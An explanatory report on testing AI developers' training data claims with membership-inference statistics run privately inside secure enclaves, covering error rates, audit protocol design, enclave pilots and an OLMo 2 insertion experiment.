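# Statistical tests of training data claims, run privately against a model

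## Training data claims and the statistics used to test them

A training data claim is an AI developer's statement that it did, or did not, train a model on specified data. Regulators, copyright holders, customers and rival governments may want to check such a claim, but the developer usually has good commercial reasons not to hand over the model or the data. Researchers call the developer the prover and the party checking the claim the verifier. Some checks are statistical. Training a language model on a text tends to slightly raise the probability it assigns to that text, so a verifier with access to those probabilities can look for the difference. One proposal is to take the measurements inside an enclave, which is isolated hardware running code that both sides have agreed on. The verifier then never sees the model, and the developer learns little about the test.

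### Inclusion, exclusion and completeness

An inclusion claim states that the developer used a given dataset. Safety material is the obvious case. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, mentions that an auditor would want to confirm the use of instruction-tuning data, which teaches a model to follow requests. The paper calls it a data subtraction attack when a developer reports the full dataset but trains on only part of it.

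An exclusion claim is a developer's statement that it kept certain data out of a model's training data. For example, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi). Developers also make exclusion claims about benchmarks. After rumours that Meta had trained its Llama 4 models on "test sets", the questions used to score finished models, the company's head of generative AI called the rumours "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

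A completeness claim states that the declared list of data leaves nothing out. European Union law requires something loosely similar from companies that provide general-purpose models, which must publish summaries of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. They list the main data collections, so even an accurate one might not show whether a particular novel was in the training data. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma aim at a much stricter version, in which the verifier gains confidence that the model came from a declared stream of data with "no undeclared updates".

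Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. If a verifier finds traces of every document on the developer's list, that supports inclusion but not completeness, because the developer may also have trained on a second, secret list. Choi and colleagues call this a data addition attack. Liu and Sharma object on this ground to checks that rely on a model's temporary overfitting to its declared data. Completeness is harder to test than the exclusion of named texts because it rules out all undeclared data, including texts that nobody thought to look for.

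### What counts as a member

A document is a member if it is in the training data and a non-member otherwise. Applying this definition requires deciding what counts as a match. For example, a developer might have trained on the exact text of a benchmark question, a copy with different punctuation, a paraphrase from a forum, or a textbook page that states the same facts. Under exact matching, only the first makes the question a member.

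*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines membership using a fixed length, a measure of how much two texts differ, and a tolerance ε. A text is a member if the training data contains any sequence of that length within ε of it. Setting ε to zero requires an exact match. A larger ε makes membership easier to satisfy and non-membership harder, because every near copy must be absent too.

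A loose definition of membership helps a developer who claims that a text was in the training data, while a strict one helps a developer who claims that it was not. Under a strict definition, a developer can truthfully deny training on a benchmark's questions after training on reworded versions of all of them. Much research uses texts that are hard to classify under either definition. Nik Khah (2026) points out in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* that a common way to build a non-member for an experiment is to change one word of a member. Most people would still consider the result the same text.

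Loosening the definition of a member does not make a weak test reliable. Because tests often fail when only exact matches count as members, some have suggested also counting texts with nearly the same meaning. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that even under this definition, someone who can tamper with the training data can push the tests' performance well below random guessing.

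A workable claim about training data states what counts as a match. To find documents that a model had not seen, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, searched 8.3 tebibytes of its released training data for verbatim overlaps of 40 words or more. The search could miss shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases, but anyone with the data can repeat it. Claims about a topic are harder to define. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering text related to biological threats out of training data, the developers used a classifier to score documents and dropped those above a threshold. Strictly, they could claim only that no document that reached the classifier and scored above the threshold stayed in the data. A statistical test needs texts to measure, so the parties would first have to turn "hazardous biology" into a list of texts.

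### Token probabilities and the trace of training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens before. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text. These products get extremely small, so researchers take logarithms and add:

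log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1–2) + …

If a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the phrase has probability 0.036. The natural logarithm of that is −3.32 nats, or −0.83 nats per token. The training loss is this per-token value with the sign reversed. A log probability closer to zero means the text was easier for the model to predict.

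Training lowers this loss. The training program computes how each of the model's weights affects the loss on a batch of text, then shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, which raises the probability of the tokens in that batch. The simplest membership test therefore measures the loss on a document and classifies the document as a member if the loss is low enough.

Training on a document once has a small effect that is hard to detect. Banaei and colleagues re-ran one official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted documents that the original run had not contained. They paired documents of similar length and difficulty and flipped a coin to decide which of the two to insert. Across 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, a single exposure raised the log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token relative to the held-out partner,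 or about 2% more probability per token. Over 1,000 tokens, that average gain makes the whole text about four billion times more probable. But ordinary documents differ from one another by far more than this, since a software licence is easy to predict and a list of telephone numbers is not. The gain also varies a great deal from document to document.

Later training also weakens the trace. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of the stage's roughly 24,000 updates kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end. Nik Khah found a similarly weak effect in two model families whose training data is public and searchable. For ordinary text at ordinary levels of duplication, the rank correlation between how often a sentence appeared in the training data and how the models scored it was near −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relation and 0 none.

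### Null hypothesis, error rates and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the dull explanation that the evidence has to overcome. Here it is that the developer did not train on the document. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give it a careful form. Imagine that the developer has collected the document x along with everything else, then flips a coin to decide whether to drop it before training. Under the null hypothesis H₀ the developer dropped it; under the alternative H₁ the developer kept it. If the test computes a score T from the model f and the document, and reports "member" whenever the score falls in a region S, its two basic rates are:

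FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | H₀]  and  TPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | H₁]

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the test wrongly classifies as members, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that it correctly identifies. Strictly, both rates are probabilities over repeated trainings of the model, but repeatedly training a large model is too expensive. Researchers usually estimate them over many documents and a single model instead.

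A toy example shows how the quantities relate. Let the score be the mean log-probability per token, and take eight documents whose status is known:

| Status | Scores |
|---|---|
| Non-members | −3.4, −3.1, −2.9, −2.0 |
| Members | −3.0, −2.6, −2.4, −1.8 |

Suppose the test classifies anything above −2.7 as a member. It correctly identifies three of the four members, a TPR of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the four non-members, an FPR of 25%. That non-member, at −2.0, might be a page of legal boilerplate that any model predicts easily. The verifier can avoid flagging it only by raising the threshold past −2.0, which lowers the TPR to 25%.

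The AUC summarises all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the table, the member has the higher score in 12 of the 16 member/non-member pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

Suppose a ninth document, of unknown status, scores −2.2. Its p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. Cooper and colleagues estimate it by counting the known non-members that score as high or higher, adding one, and dividing by the number of non-members plus one. Here that is (1 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.4, which is no evidence of membership. With four non-members, the p-value cannot fall below 0.2. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 non-members, and 0.01 takes at least 99. The calculation also assumes that the unknown document resembles the comparison documents in everything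 except possible membership, and much of the dispute over these tests is about that assumption.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for 80% power at the 5% level, given a very close reference model. A reference model is one that did not train on the tested documents, and it is used to estimate how the target would have scored them without training on them. Under these conditions, the test would detect a developer's use of a collection like this one four times in five, and would wrongly indicate use one time in twenty when the developer had not used it.

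Statistical power matters most for exclusion claims, where the developer asserts the null hypothesis. A high p-value doesn't confirm the claim, because the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. Cooper and colleagues say that failing to extract a text from a model is not evidence that the text was absent from the training data.

### Why a low false-positive rate matters more than AUC

A verdict of "member" may amount to accusing a company of breaking a licence, lying to a regulator or violating a treaty. Zhang and colleagues describe the FPR as the chance of wrongly accusing the developer. AUC is a poor guide to that chance because it averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all non-member documents.

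The standard demonstration comes from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They ran the simple loss test on an image classifier with equal numbers of members and non-members. It was right 60% of the time overall, but with the FPR held to 0.1% it caught no members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test rates most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right that they were non-members, so for that model it worked much better for ruling images out. They compare it with a hypothetical test that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on everything else. That test's AUC would be only about 0.51, but its few accusations would all be correct.

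The same gap appears in language models. With the original training run as its reference, the main test in the OLMo experiment had an AUC of 0.767. At a 1% FPR, with one threshold for all kinds of text, it caught 3.8% of members. If a verifier applied it to 10,000 documents of which 100 were members, it would flag about 4 members and 99 non-members, so roughly 96% of the accusations would be false. If half of the documents were members, it would flag 190 members and 50 non-members, and most accusations would be right. A false positive rate that sounds strict can therefore be far too high when violations are rare, and the verifier generally doesn't know how rare they are.

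### Where the proposal comes from

In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud posed the problem of proof-of-training-data, which is to find a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of model weights. With high probability, the protocol should pass an honest developer and fail one who reports different data. In their solution, the developer discloses a record of the training run for the verifier to check. They accept that any practical check will almost certainly miss a report that is wrong about only a few data points, and they concentrate on large deviations. They also assume that the verifier is allowed to see the weights and data and will keep them secret, leaving confidentiality to future work.

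An enclave can supply that confidentiality. Each party encrypts its inputs so that only one specific program, on specific hardware, can read them, and both can inspect the program in advance. The hardware runs the program in isolation, releases only the outputs agreed beforehand, perhaps just a pass or fail, and signs the result to prove which program produced it. Chip makers sell versions of this as Confidential Computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it for confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but they expect current implementations to be hackable. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), also doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

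These reports on international agreements offer little on statistical tests of training data, though they are sometimes taken as the source of the whole idea. Scher and Thiergart cover three goals: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not running a large training run, and confirming that model evaluations are authentic. Harack, Trager and colleagues contribute a general point about negative claims in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of varied evidence.

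Baker and colleagues come closest. They want developers to declare their training data, among other things, and verifiers to check that the declarations are correct and complete. Their table of ways to catch faked training records includes models' tendency to memorize the data they trained on most recently, which they take from Choi and colleagues. They also list audits of the declared data itself, such as comparing token frequencies with expected values or tracing documents to their origin, but judge that such audits cannot meet any of their verification goals on their own. None of this is membership inference on a finished model. That method grew out of privacy research, where the usual question was whether an attacker could learn that a particular person's record was in a training set.

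## How a test runs inside an enclave

Suppose a market research firm believes that a developer trained a model on its paywalled reports, and the developer denies it. The firm gives a verifier 1,000 of the reports, plus 1,000 similar ones that it wrote but never released. The developer won't hand over the model, and the verifier doesn't want the developer to know which reports it chose. Researchers have mostly built enclave systems for safety evaluations, but nearly all of the steps also apply to a dispute like this one.

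### The steps of a run

The verifier and the developer begin by writing down the claim, the test code, the threshold for a positive result and the output the enclave may release. *Auditor in a box*, which describes a prototype for private audits, calls this document a plan and requires both parties to sign it. Without a plan, the verifier could choose a threshold after seeing the scores, and the developer could escape a bad result by arguing about what the claim meant.

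Both sides also read the code, because a program that can open a network connection could send out the weights. Sharing the code is awkward when it contains trade secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) lets each party black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

One party then starts the enclave, and both check what is running on it. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The chip signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Each party compares them with the values it expects, which it can work out by building the same software from public source code. Each party also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so that nobody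 can pass off an old report as new. A verifier who skips this check may be connected to an ordinary computer that returns whatever scores the developer chooses.

Next, the two sides commit to their inputs. In the system built for *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the test data, then signs a statement tying all three hashes to the result. For a membership test, the developer should publish the hash of the weights before the verifier uploads anything, so that the developer can't swap in a different model. Before any scores exist, the verifier should publish a hash of the documents, each labelled as a suspected member or a known non-member, so that it can't drop documents that weaken its case. The verifier should also add a long random string before hashing, because otherwise the developer could hash every document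 in its own collection and look for matches.

A hash of the weights identifies the model in the enclave, but customers may be using a different one. The developer could train a second model without the reports and submit that. Schnabl and colleagues therefore also serve the model to customers from an enclave, which compares the hash of the weights with the one in the audit record and does not run if they differ. Microsoft's Azure cloud has a service with some of the same features. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service publishes a policy listing the versions of the model and its surrounding software that it has approved. A developer that serves its model on ordinary hardware cannot prove in this way that customers are using the tested model. The verifier could compare the public service's answers with those of the tested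 model, but two versions of a model may answer most questions alike.

The deployed model has usually had further training to make it a useful assistant, which might erase the evidence. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues put their model through the official version of this training, and 89% of the average effect of seeing a document remained.

The enclave now runs each document through the model and records the log-probability of every token. The plan has to fix the settings for this step, because a developer free to choose them could pick ones that obscure the result. Banaei and colleagues cut documents into windows of 4,096 tokens, carried no context from one window to the next, and averaged over all the tokens. They gave the assistant versions of the model plain text, without chat formatting. Schnabl and colleagues rounded their model's weights to 4 bits so that it would fit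 in the enclave, and had the enclave certify that the rounded model came from the original. Rounding like this may barely change a benchmark score but still distort a difference of 0.02 nats per token, so the plan has to fix the numerical precision too.

The enclave then compares the scores of the firm's reports with those of the unreleased reports, with the scores the same reports get from a reference model, or with both. Without a comparison, a verifier can't tell whether the reports score well because the model was trained on them or only because they follow a predictable house style. A reference model is more useful the closer it is to the tested model in everything except the disputed data.

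Last, the enclave releases only the verdict. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) limits each answer to true, false, unsure or error. Each answer therefore carries at most 2 bits of information, so a verifier who asks 40 questions learns at most 80 bits. If the enclave instead released the token log-probabilities for all 2,000 documents, the verifier would get about eight million numbers computed from the secret weights.

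The verdict may be wrong, so *Auditor in a box* proposes an appeal in which the accused party submits evidence that clears it to the enclave. The reasoning is that if an accusation is mistaken, such evidence exists somewhere. This works for a misread chat message, but less well for a developer wrongly accused of training on a report. The developer would have to show that the report was absent from everything it trained on, which the verifier already doubts.

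### What the verifier gains, and what the developer has to supply

Outside testers usually work through a commercial interface. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to models' internals and training data as highly limited and at the developer's discretion. An enclave could make developers more willing to grant that access, but they would still be free not to load anything into it.

| Material | What it allows | What the developer has to do |
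|---|---|---|
| Exact token probabilities | Any test based on how probable the model finds a text | Load the final weights and the code that runs them |
| Intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Comparing scores from before and after the disputed data entered training | Keep the copies and load them |
| Declared training data | Searching for the documents directly | Load the data, or open it to a search program in the enclave |
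| Reference model | Estimating how each document would have scored without training on it | Train a second model, or supply the recipe and data for one |

Only the first row is required. With the weights loaded, the enclave can compute the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, which some membership tests need and a commercial interface may not provide. The developer has to agree to each of the other rows separately, and might refuse because checkpoints reveal how it trains its models or because a second model costs too much. An early checkpoint is the cheapest kind of reference model, but the developer has to show that it predates the disputed data.

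A direct search that finds the document is more decisive than any statistical test. Rowstron's prototype shows one way to search privately. The developer hashes every file in its collection, and a language model inside an enclave reads files on request and answers the verifier's questions about them. If a file doesn't match its recorded hash, the audit stops. Rowstron tried this on the code behind 21 computer science papers, not on training data. The design is also weak at proving that a document is absent, because the developer's own computer runs the search tool. The hashes protect only the files that the auditor opens, so they don't guarantee that a search returned every match. To support a claim that a document was excluded, the enclave should scan the whole collection itself.

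Even a complete scan covers only the data that the developer declared. Liu and Sharma try to close this gap with signed records made during training.

### Keeping the documents hidden

If the developer learns which documents the verifier will use before committing to the weights, it can prepare the model for the test. A developer that had trained on the firm's reports could run a little extra training to make those 1,000 less probable. If it also had the unreleased reports, it could train on them until both groups scored alike. A developer making an inclusion claim has the opposite incentive. If it says it trained on a large safety dataset and knows which 500 examples the verifier will check, it can train on only those.

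After the developer commits to the weights, it cannot change what the enclave will measure. The verifier still has reason to keep the documents secret, because it may want to test the next model with them. Google DeepMind had a similar motive for its pilot of private evaluations in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model trained on test questions to a student who has peeked at the exam.

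The developer in the example knows that the dispute is about the firm's reports, so it could try to suppress all of them. The verifier can hide only its selection and the unreleased reports. Hiding the unreleased reports matters more because they are hard to replace.

### Fixing the threshold and the number of tests

If the verifier runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and reports any positive result, the chance of at least one false accusation against an honest developer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Repeated testing can also help a dishonest developer. A test with 80% power misses a false claim 20% of the time, so a developer that can keep submitting new versions will probably pass eventually.

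| Independent tests | An honest developer fails at least once | A dishonest developer passes at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |

Real tests often reuse the same documents or similar models, so their errors overlap and these chances grow more slowly. But it is easy to run 20 tests without meaning to, because trying four ways of scoring at five thresholds each is enough. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best score.

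The verifier can protect an honest developer by dividing the permitted error among the tests. Running twenty tests at 0.25% each keeps the overall chance of a false accusation to at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. Each test then needs more data. A p-value based on counting non-members requires at least 399 non-members to reach 0.25%, and keeping the same power takes roughly twice as many matched pairs as a single test at 5%.

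To guard against a dishonest developer, the plan should name one model and count every submission. In the procedure of Trask and colleagues, the only special privilege of the party that starts the enclave is that it can switch the enclave off. A developer that hosts the enclave could therefore end a run it expected to lose, blame a technical fault and ask for another. If the parties publicly record each run when it starts, others can at least see that a run was abandoned, and the plan can treat it as a failure.

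### What a run costs

Scoring is cheap. A model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter and each token. Active parameters are the ones that the model uses for a given token, since many large models use only part of their weights at a time. For 2,000 documents of 4,096 tokens and a model with 1 trillion active parameters, the total is:

2 × 10¹² × 2,000 × 4,096 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

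A training run of 10²⁶ operations is about six million times larger than the scoring. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do around 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, the scoring would take about 11 chip-hours.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which requires at least 25 H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes apiece. The enclave then has to span several machines with encrypted links between them, which Trask and colleagues list as future work.

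The enclave also slows the computation, by an amount that depends on the hardware and the job. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports a loss of speed below 7% for most ordinary queries, and near zero for larger models and longer texts. Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, reports losses of 13–22% on the newer B300 chip for models that use all their weights at once, and up to 25% for those that use only some. The chip still computes at nearly full speed, and the delay comes from encrypting the data that moves in and out of it. Phala's figures are for generating text one token at a time. Scoring a finished document needs far fewer exchanges between the chip and the rest of the computer, so the loss should be smaller. Even a 38% slowdown would add only about four hours to the 11 hours.

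Training a reference model takes far more compute than scoring. Repeating the original run without the disputed data would take another 10²⁶ operations. Banaei and colleagues avoided repeating a full run by starting from a checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens and re-running only the last 50 billion, about 1.2% of the total. The same share of a 10²⁶-operation run is still some 75,000 times the compute needed for scoring, and the shortcut works only if the disputed data entered training in that last stage. The verifier rarely has the data to train a reference model, so the developer would probably have to do it. The verifier would then need proof that the developer left out the disputed documents, which is another exclusion claim.

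### What researchers have tried

None of the main enclave pilots tested whether a document was in a model's training data. The enclave projects have mostly run ordinary evaluations, in which the verifier keeps a set of questions secret. There is some official interest in related tests. In early 2026, the French data protection authority CNIL (2026) and three other public bodies invited organisations to come forward if they wanted to check their models for memorized training data.

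OpenMined ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud to run GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants, who were already on a call, spent the rest agreeing on what to run. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this pilot had no real secrets to protect.

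Schnabl and colleagues ran a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, using ordinary processors without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU outside an enclave. 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors outside one, and $0.12 on the GPU. Doing without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave then more than doubled it.

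The largest model in these trials was GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran it in an enclave on eight Nvidia H200 chips, in a setup that lets an auditor study a model's internal signals without seeing the weights. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a slowdown of 6.7% in ordinary use and 33.4% with the tools for recording internal signals attached. These measurements come by way of Tinfoil, which supplied the platform and calls such a setup a verifiable clean room. A membership test needs only the output probabilities, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a conference abstract describing a very similar design, gives no measurements. It rates the underlying enclave technology as ready for use but says the layer for running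 evaluations still needs to be built and tested.

Google's pilot in 2026 was the first in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Trask and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, on one H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, supplied unreleased safety prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second set. The pilot hid the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators, but the protection had some gaps. Google did not rewrite all of its private code in a form that AVERI could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and they had to rely on Google's own services to sign and verify the report on what was running.

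These gaps would matter more in a dispute over training data. The security of a cloud enclave depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user. In the pilot, Google both provided the cloud and owned the model. That may be acceptable when the two sides cooperate on a safety evaluation, but a verifier who suspects a developer of lying about its data would want someone else to run the hardware and check the signatures.

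The project closest to a training data test is *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), which uses signed statements instead of membership inference. Duddu and colleagues trained small models inside an Intel enclave, which then signed a statement linking the hash of the training data to the hash of the finished model. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the time that training took in the same enclave without them. The largest model had 14.7 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than GLM-5.1. Duddu and colleagues call membership inference "unreliable and ineffective for auditing", and a signed statement is stronger evidence. But the enclave can produce one only if the developer trains the model there from the start, so the method doesn't work for a model already trained elsewhere.

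## Testing whether one document was used

The simplest score for a single document is the model's average loss on it, which depends both on whether the model trained on the text and on how predictable the text is. Most alternatives try to remove the effect of predictability.

### Scores that need only the tested model

The table gives invented log-probabilities for each word after the first in the sentence "The customer paid us in turnips", treating each word as one token. The columns μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the next token's log-probability if that token were sampled from the model's own predictions. The last column comes from a reference model that was not trained on the sentence.

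| Token | Log-probability ℓ | μ | σ | (ℓ − μ) / σ | ℓ under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| customer | −6.9 | −7.1 | 2.0 | +0.1 | −6.9 |
| paid | −3.1 | −3.9 | 1.6 | +0.5 | −3.1 |
| us | −2.4 | −2.7 | 1.5 | +0.2 | −2.5 |
| in | −1.6 | −2.2 | 1.5 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| turnips | −9.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −3.5 | −9.7 |

All the scores below point the same way, so that a higher value suggests membership. T is the number of scored tokens.

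The loss score is the mean log-probability:

loss score = (1/T) Σ ℓₜ = −23.0 / 5 = −4.6

It corrects for the length of the text and nothing else.

The zlib score divides the total log-probability by the size of the text in bytes after compression with zlib, a standard file compressor:

zlib score = Σ ℓₜ / (compressed size) = −23.0 / 39 = −0.59

Repetitive text compresses well, so the predictability of a page of boilerplate counts for less. But zlib detects only repetition, so it cannot discount text that is easy to predict because it states well-known facts. It also needs longer texts than this 31-character sentence, which grows to 39 bytes when compressed.

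Min-K% averages only the least probable K% of tokens. With K = 40, those are "customer" and "turnips":

Min-K% = (−6.9 − 9.0) / 2 = −7.95

The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on the text would have raised those probabilities. The test ignores the easy words because nearly any model would predict them.

Min-K%++ also corrects for how open each position is. Thousands of nouns could follow "The", so every one of them is improbable and "customer" is no surprise. After "paid us in" the model expects "cash" or "full", so "turnips" is a real surprise. The score rescales each token by μ and σ before averaging the lowest K%:

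Min-K%++ = (−3.5 + 0.1) / 2 = −1.7

Banaei and colleagues, who used K = 20, also tried a simpler score they call surprise, which is the average of ℓ − μ over all the tokens. Here it is −1.02.

### Scores that use reference models

A reference model gives a more direct estimate of how predictable the text was. The reference ratio subtracts the reference model's mean log-probability from the tested model's:

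reference ratio = (1/T) Σ (ℓₜ − ℓₜ reference) = −4.60 − (−4.76) = 0.16 nats per token

If both models assign a text the same probability, the log ratio is zero, however high that probability is. But any difference in the models' training also changes the ratio, not only whether the text was used.

The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for a further problem. Some documents' scores vary a lot from one training run to the next, and a gain of 0.16 means little for such a document. LiRA therefore trains many reference models, some with the document and some without. It fits one distribution to the scores from each group, then asks which distribution better explains the tested model's score s:

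Λ = p(s | trained with the document) / p(s | trained without it)

Suppose that models trained without the turnip sentence average −4.76 and those trained with it average −4.65, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. The tested model's −4.60 is then about 3.2 times as probable if it was trained with the sentence as if it was not. If the standard deviation were 0.50, the ratio would be only about 1.05.

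RMIA, a rival method, compares the document's gain over the reference models with the gains of other texts from the same population, and counts how many of them the document beats. *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization* (Tao and Shokri, 2026) replaces this count with a continuous measure, which needs fewer comparison texts, and also scores individual tokens. When Tao and Shokri fine-tuned GPT-2 models on data with the private details marked, the words the models had memorized from the texts with the highest overall scores were mostly not private. A verifier who cares about one confidential figure in a report may therefore learn more from the scores of that figure's tokens than from the score of the whole document.

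### The OLMo 2 experiment

The best evidence on how these scores perform comes from the re-run of OLMo 2 1B's final 50-billion-token training stage. The Allen Institute for AI had released the checkpoint from the start of that stage and the results of several runs that began from it. A random seed fixes the order of the data, so outsiders can reconstruct exactly what data each run used.

Banaei and colleagues assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. They grouped candidates by source and length, sorted them by their difficulty for the starting checkpoint, and paired neighbours before flipping the coin. The inserted documents replaced about 0.2% of the official stage's 12.2 million chunks of text, and everything else stayed in its original position. Some documents went in several times, and some were edited or synthetic texts for side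 experiments. The main results use the 4,832 pairs of unseen, ordinary documents that went in once.

The Allen Institute's own run with the same seed then served as the reference. It started from the same checkpoint and saw the same data in the same order, except for the insertions. It therefore closely approximates the model that would have existed without the inserted documents, a reference that a verifier would almost never have.

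The coin flip matters because it removes the usual excuse for a good result. If members were older or simpler than non-members, a score could separate them without detecting training at all. Here the two groups differ only by chance. The results for documents seen once were:

| Score | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Zlib | 0.517 | 1.2% |
| Loss | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.559 | 1.5% |
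| Surprise | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| Reference ratio, exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Standardized ratio, exact counterfactual | 0.778 | 8.8% |

Random guessing would catch 1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, so the scores without a reference are practically useless on a single document. They mostly measure how difficult a text is, and the pairing made members and non-members equally difficult.

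The exact counterfactual helps a lot but still misses more than 96% of members. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so training had a clear effect. But the difference within a pair had a mean of 0.0221 nats per token and a standard deviation of 0.0309. A verifier testing a single document also has no partner to subtract, and the scores of unseen documents changed by widely varying amounts too. There was no separate group of obviously memorized documents. Combining the ratio with Min-K% raised the AUC to 0.816, but the test still caught only 5.0% of members at a 1% FPR.

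### Standardized scores and separate thresholds

The reference ratio treats a short post and a long paper alike, although an average over 100 tokens is much noisier than one over 10,000. The standardized ratio divides the average difference by its estimated standard error:

standardized ratio = d̄ / (s / √T_eff)

Here d̄ is the reference ratio, s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two models' token log-probabilities, and T_eff is the number of tokens, reduced to account for correlation between neighbouring tokens. Suppose two documents both have a ratio of 0.05 and an s of 0.5. If one has 100 effective tokens and the other has 10,000, their standardized ratios are 1 and 10.

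Standardizing barely changed the AUC but more than doubled the TPR at a 1% FPR, from 3.8% to 8.8%. At a 0.1% FPR, the TPR rose from 0.19% to 2.94%. Most of the gain was on long documents. Of the 427 members that the standardized score identified at a 1% FPR, 399 were arXiv papers.

The choice of threshold makes an even bigger difference. Non-member arXiv papers scored higher than other non-members because most of the inserted text came from arXiv, and training on it made similar papers more predictable. A single threshold for all documents has to be higher than those papers' scores, so most Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts fall below it. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the plain ratio identified 16.5% of members at a 1% FPR, and the standardized ratio identified 31.4%.

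Detection rates varied widely by type of document. With a separate threshold for each type, the plain ratio caught 52.0% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. The average effect of training was about the same for both, but the posts are short and formulaic, so their scores vary less and a small shift is easier to detect. Standardizing raised the detection rate for newly created Wikipedia pages from 8.5% to 28.5%, and for arXiv papers from 5.5% to 12.5%. These rates are less stable than the pooled ones, since a 1% threshold for a group of 1,000 non-members depends on only about ten of them.

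A verifier can use separate thresholds only if it has enough non-members of the same kind. The market research firm in the earlier example would need its own unreleased reports rather than a mix of news articles.

Scoring more of a document improves the test only up to a point. For arXiv papers of at least 4,096 tokens, scoring the first 16 tokens gave an AUC of 0.587, and scoring the first 4,096 gave 0.726. Scoring the rest of the paper added only 0.003, because most of the remaining variation was between documents, and scoring more text from the same document does not reduce it.

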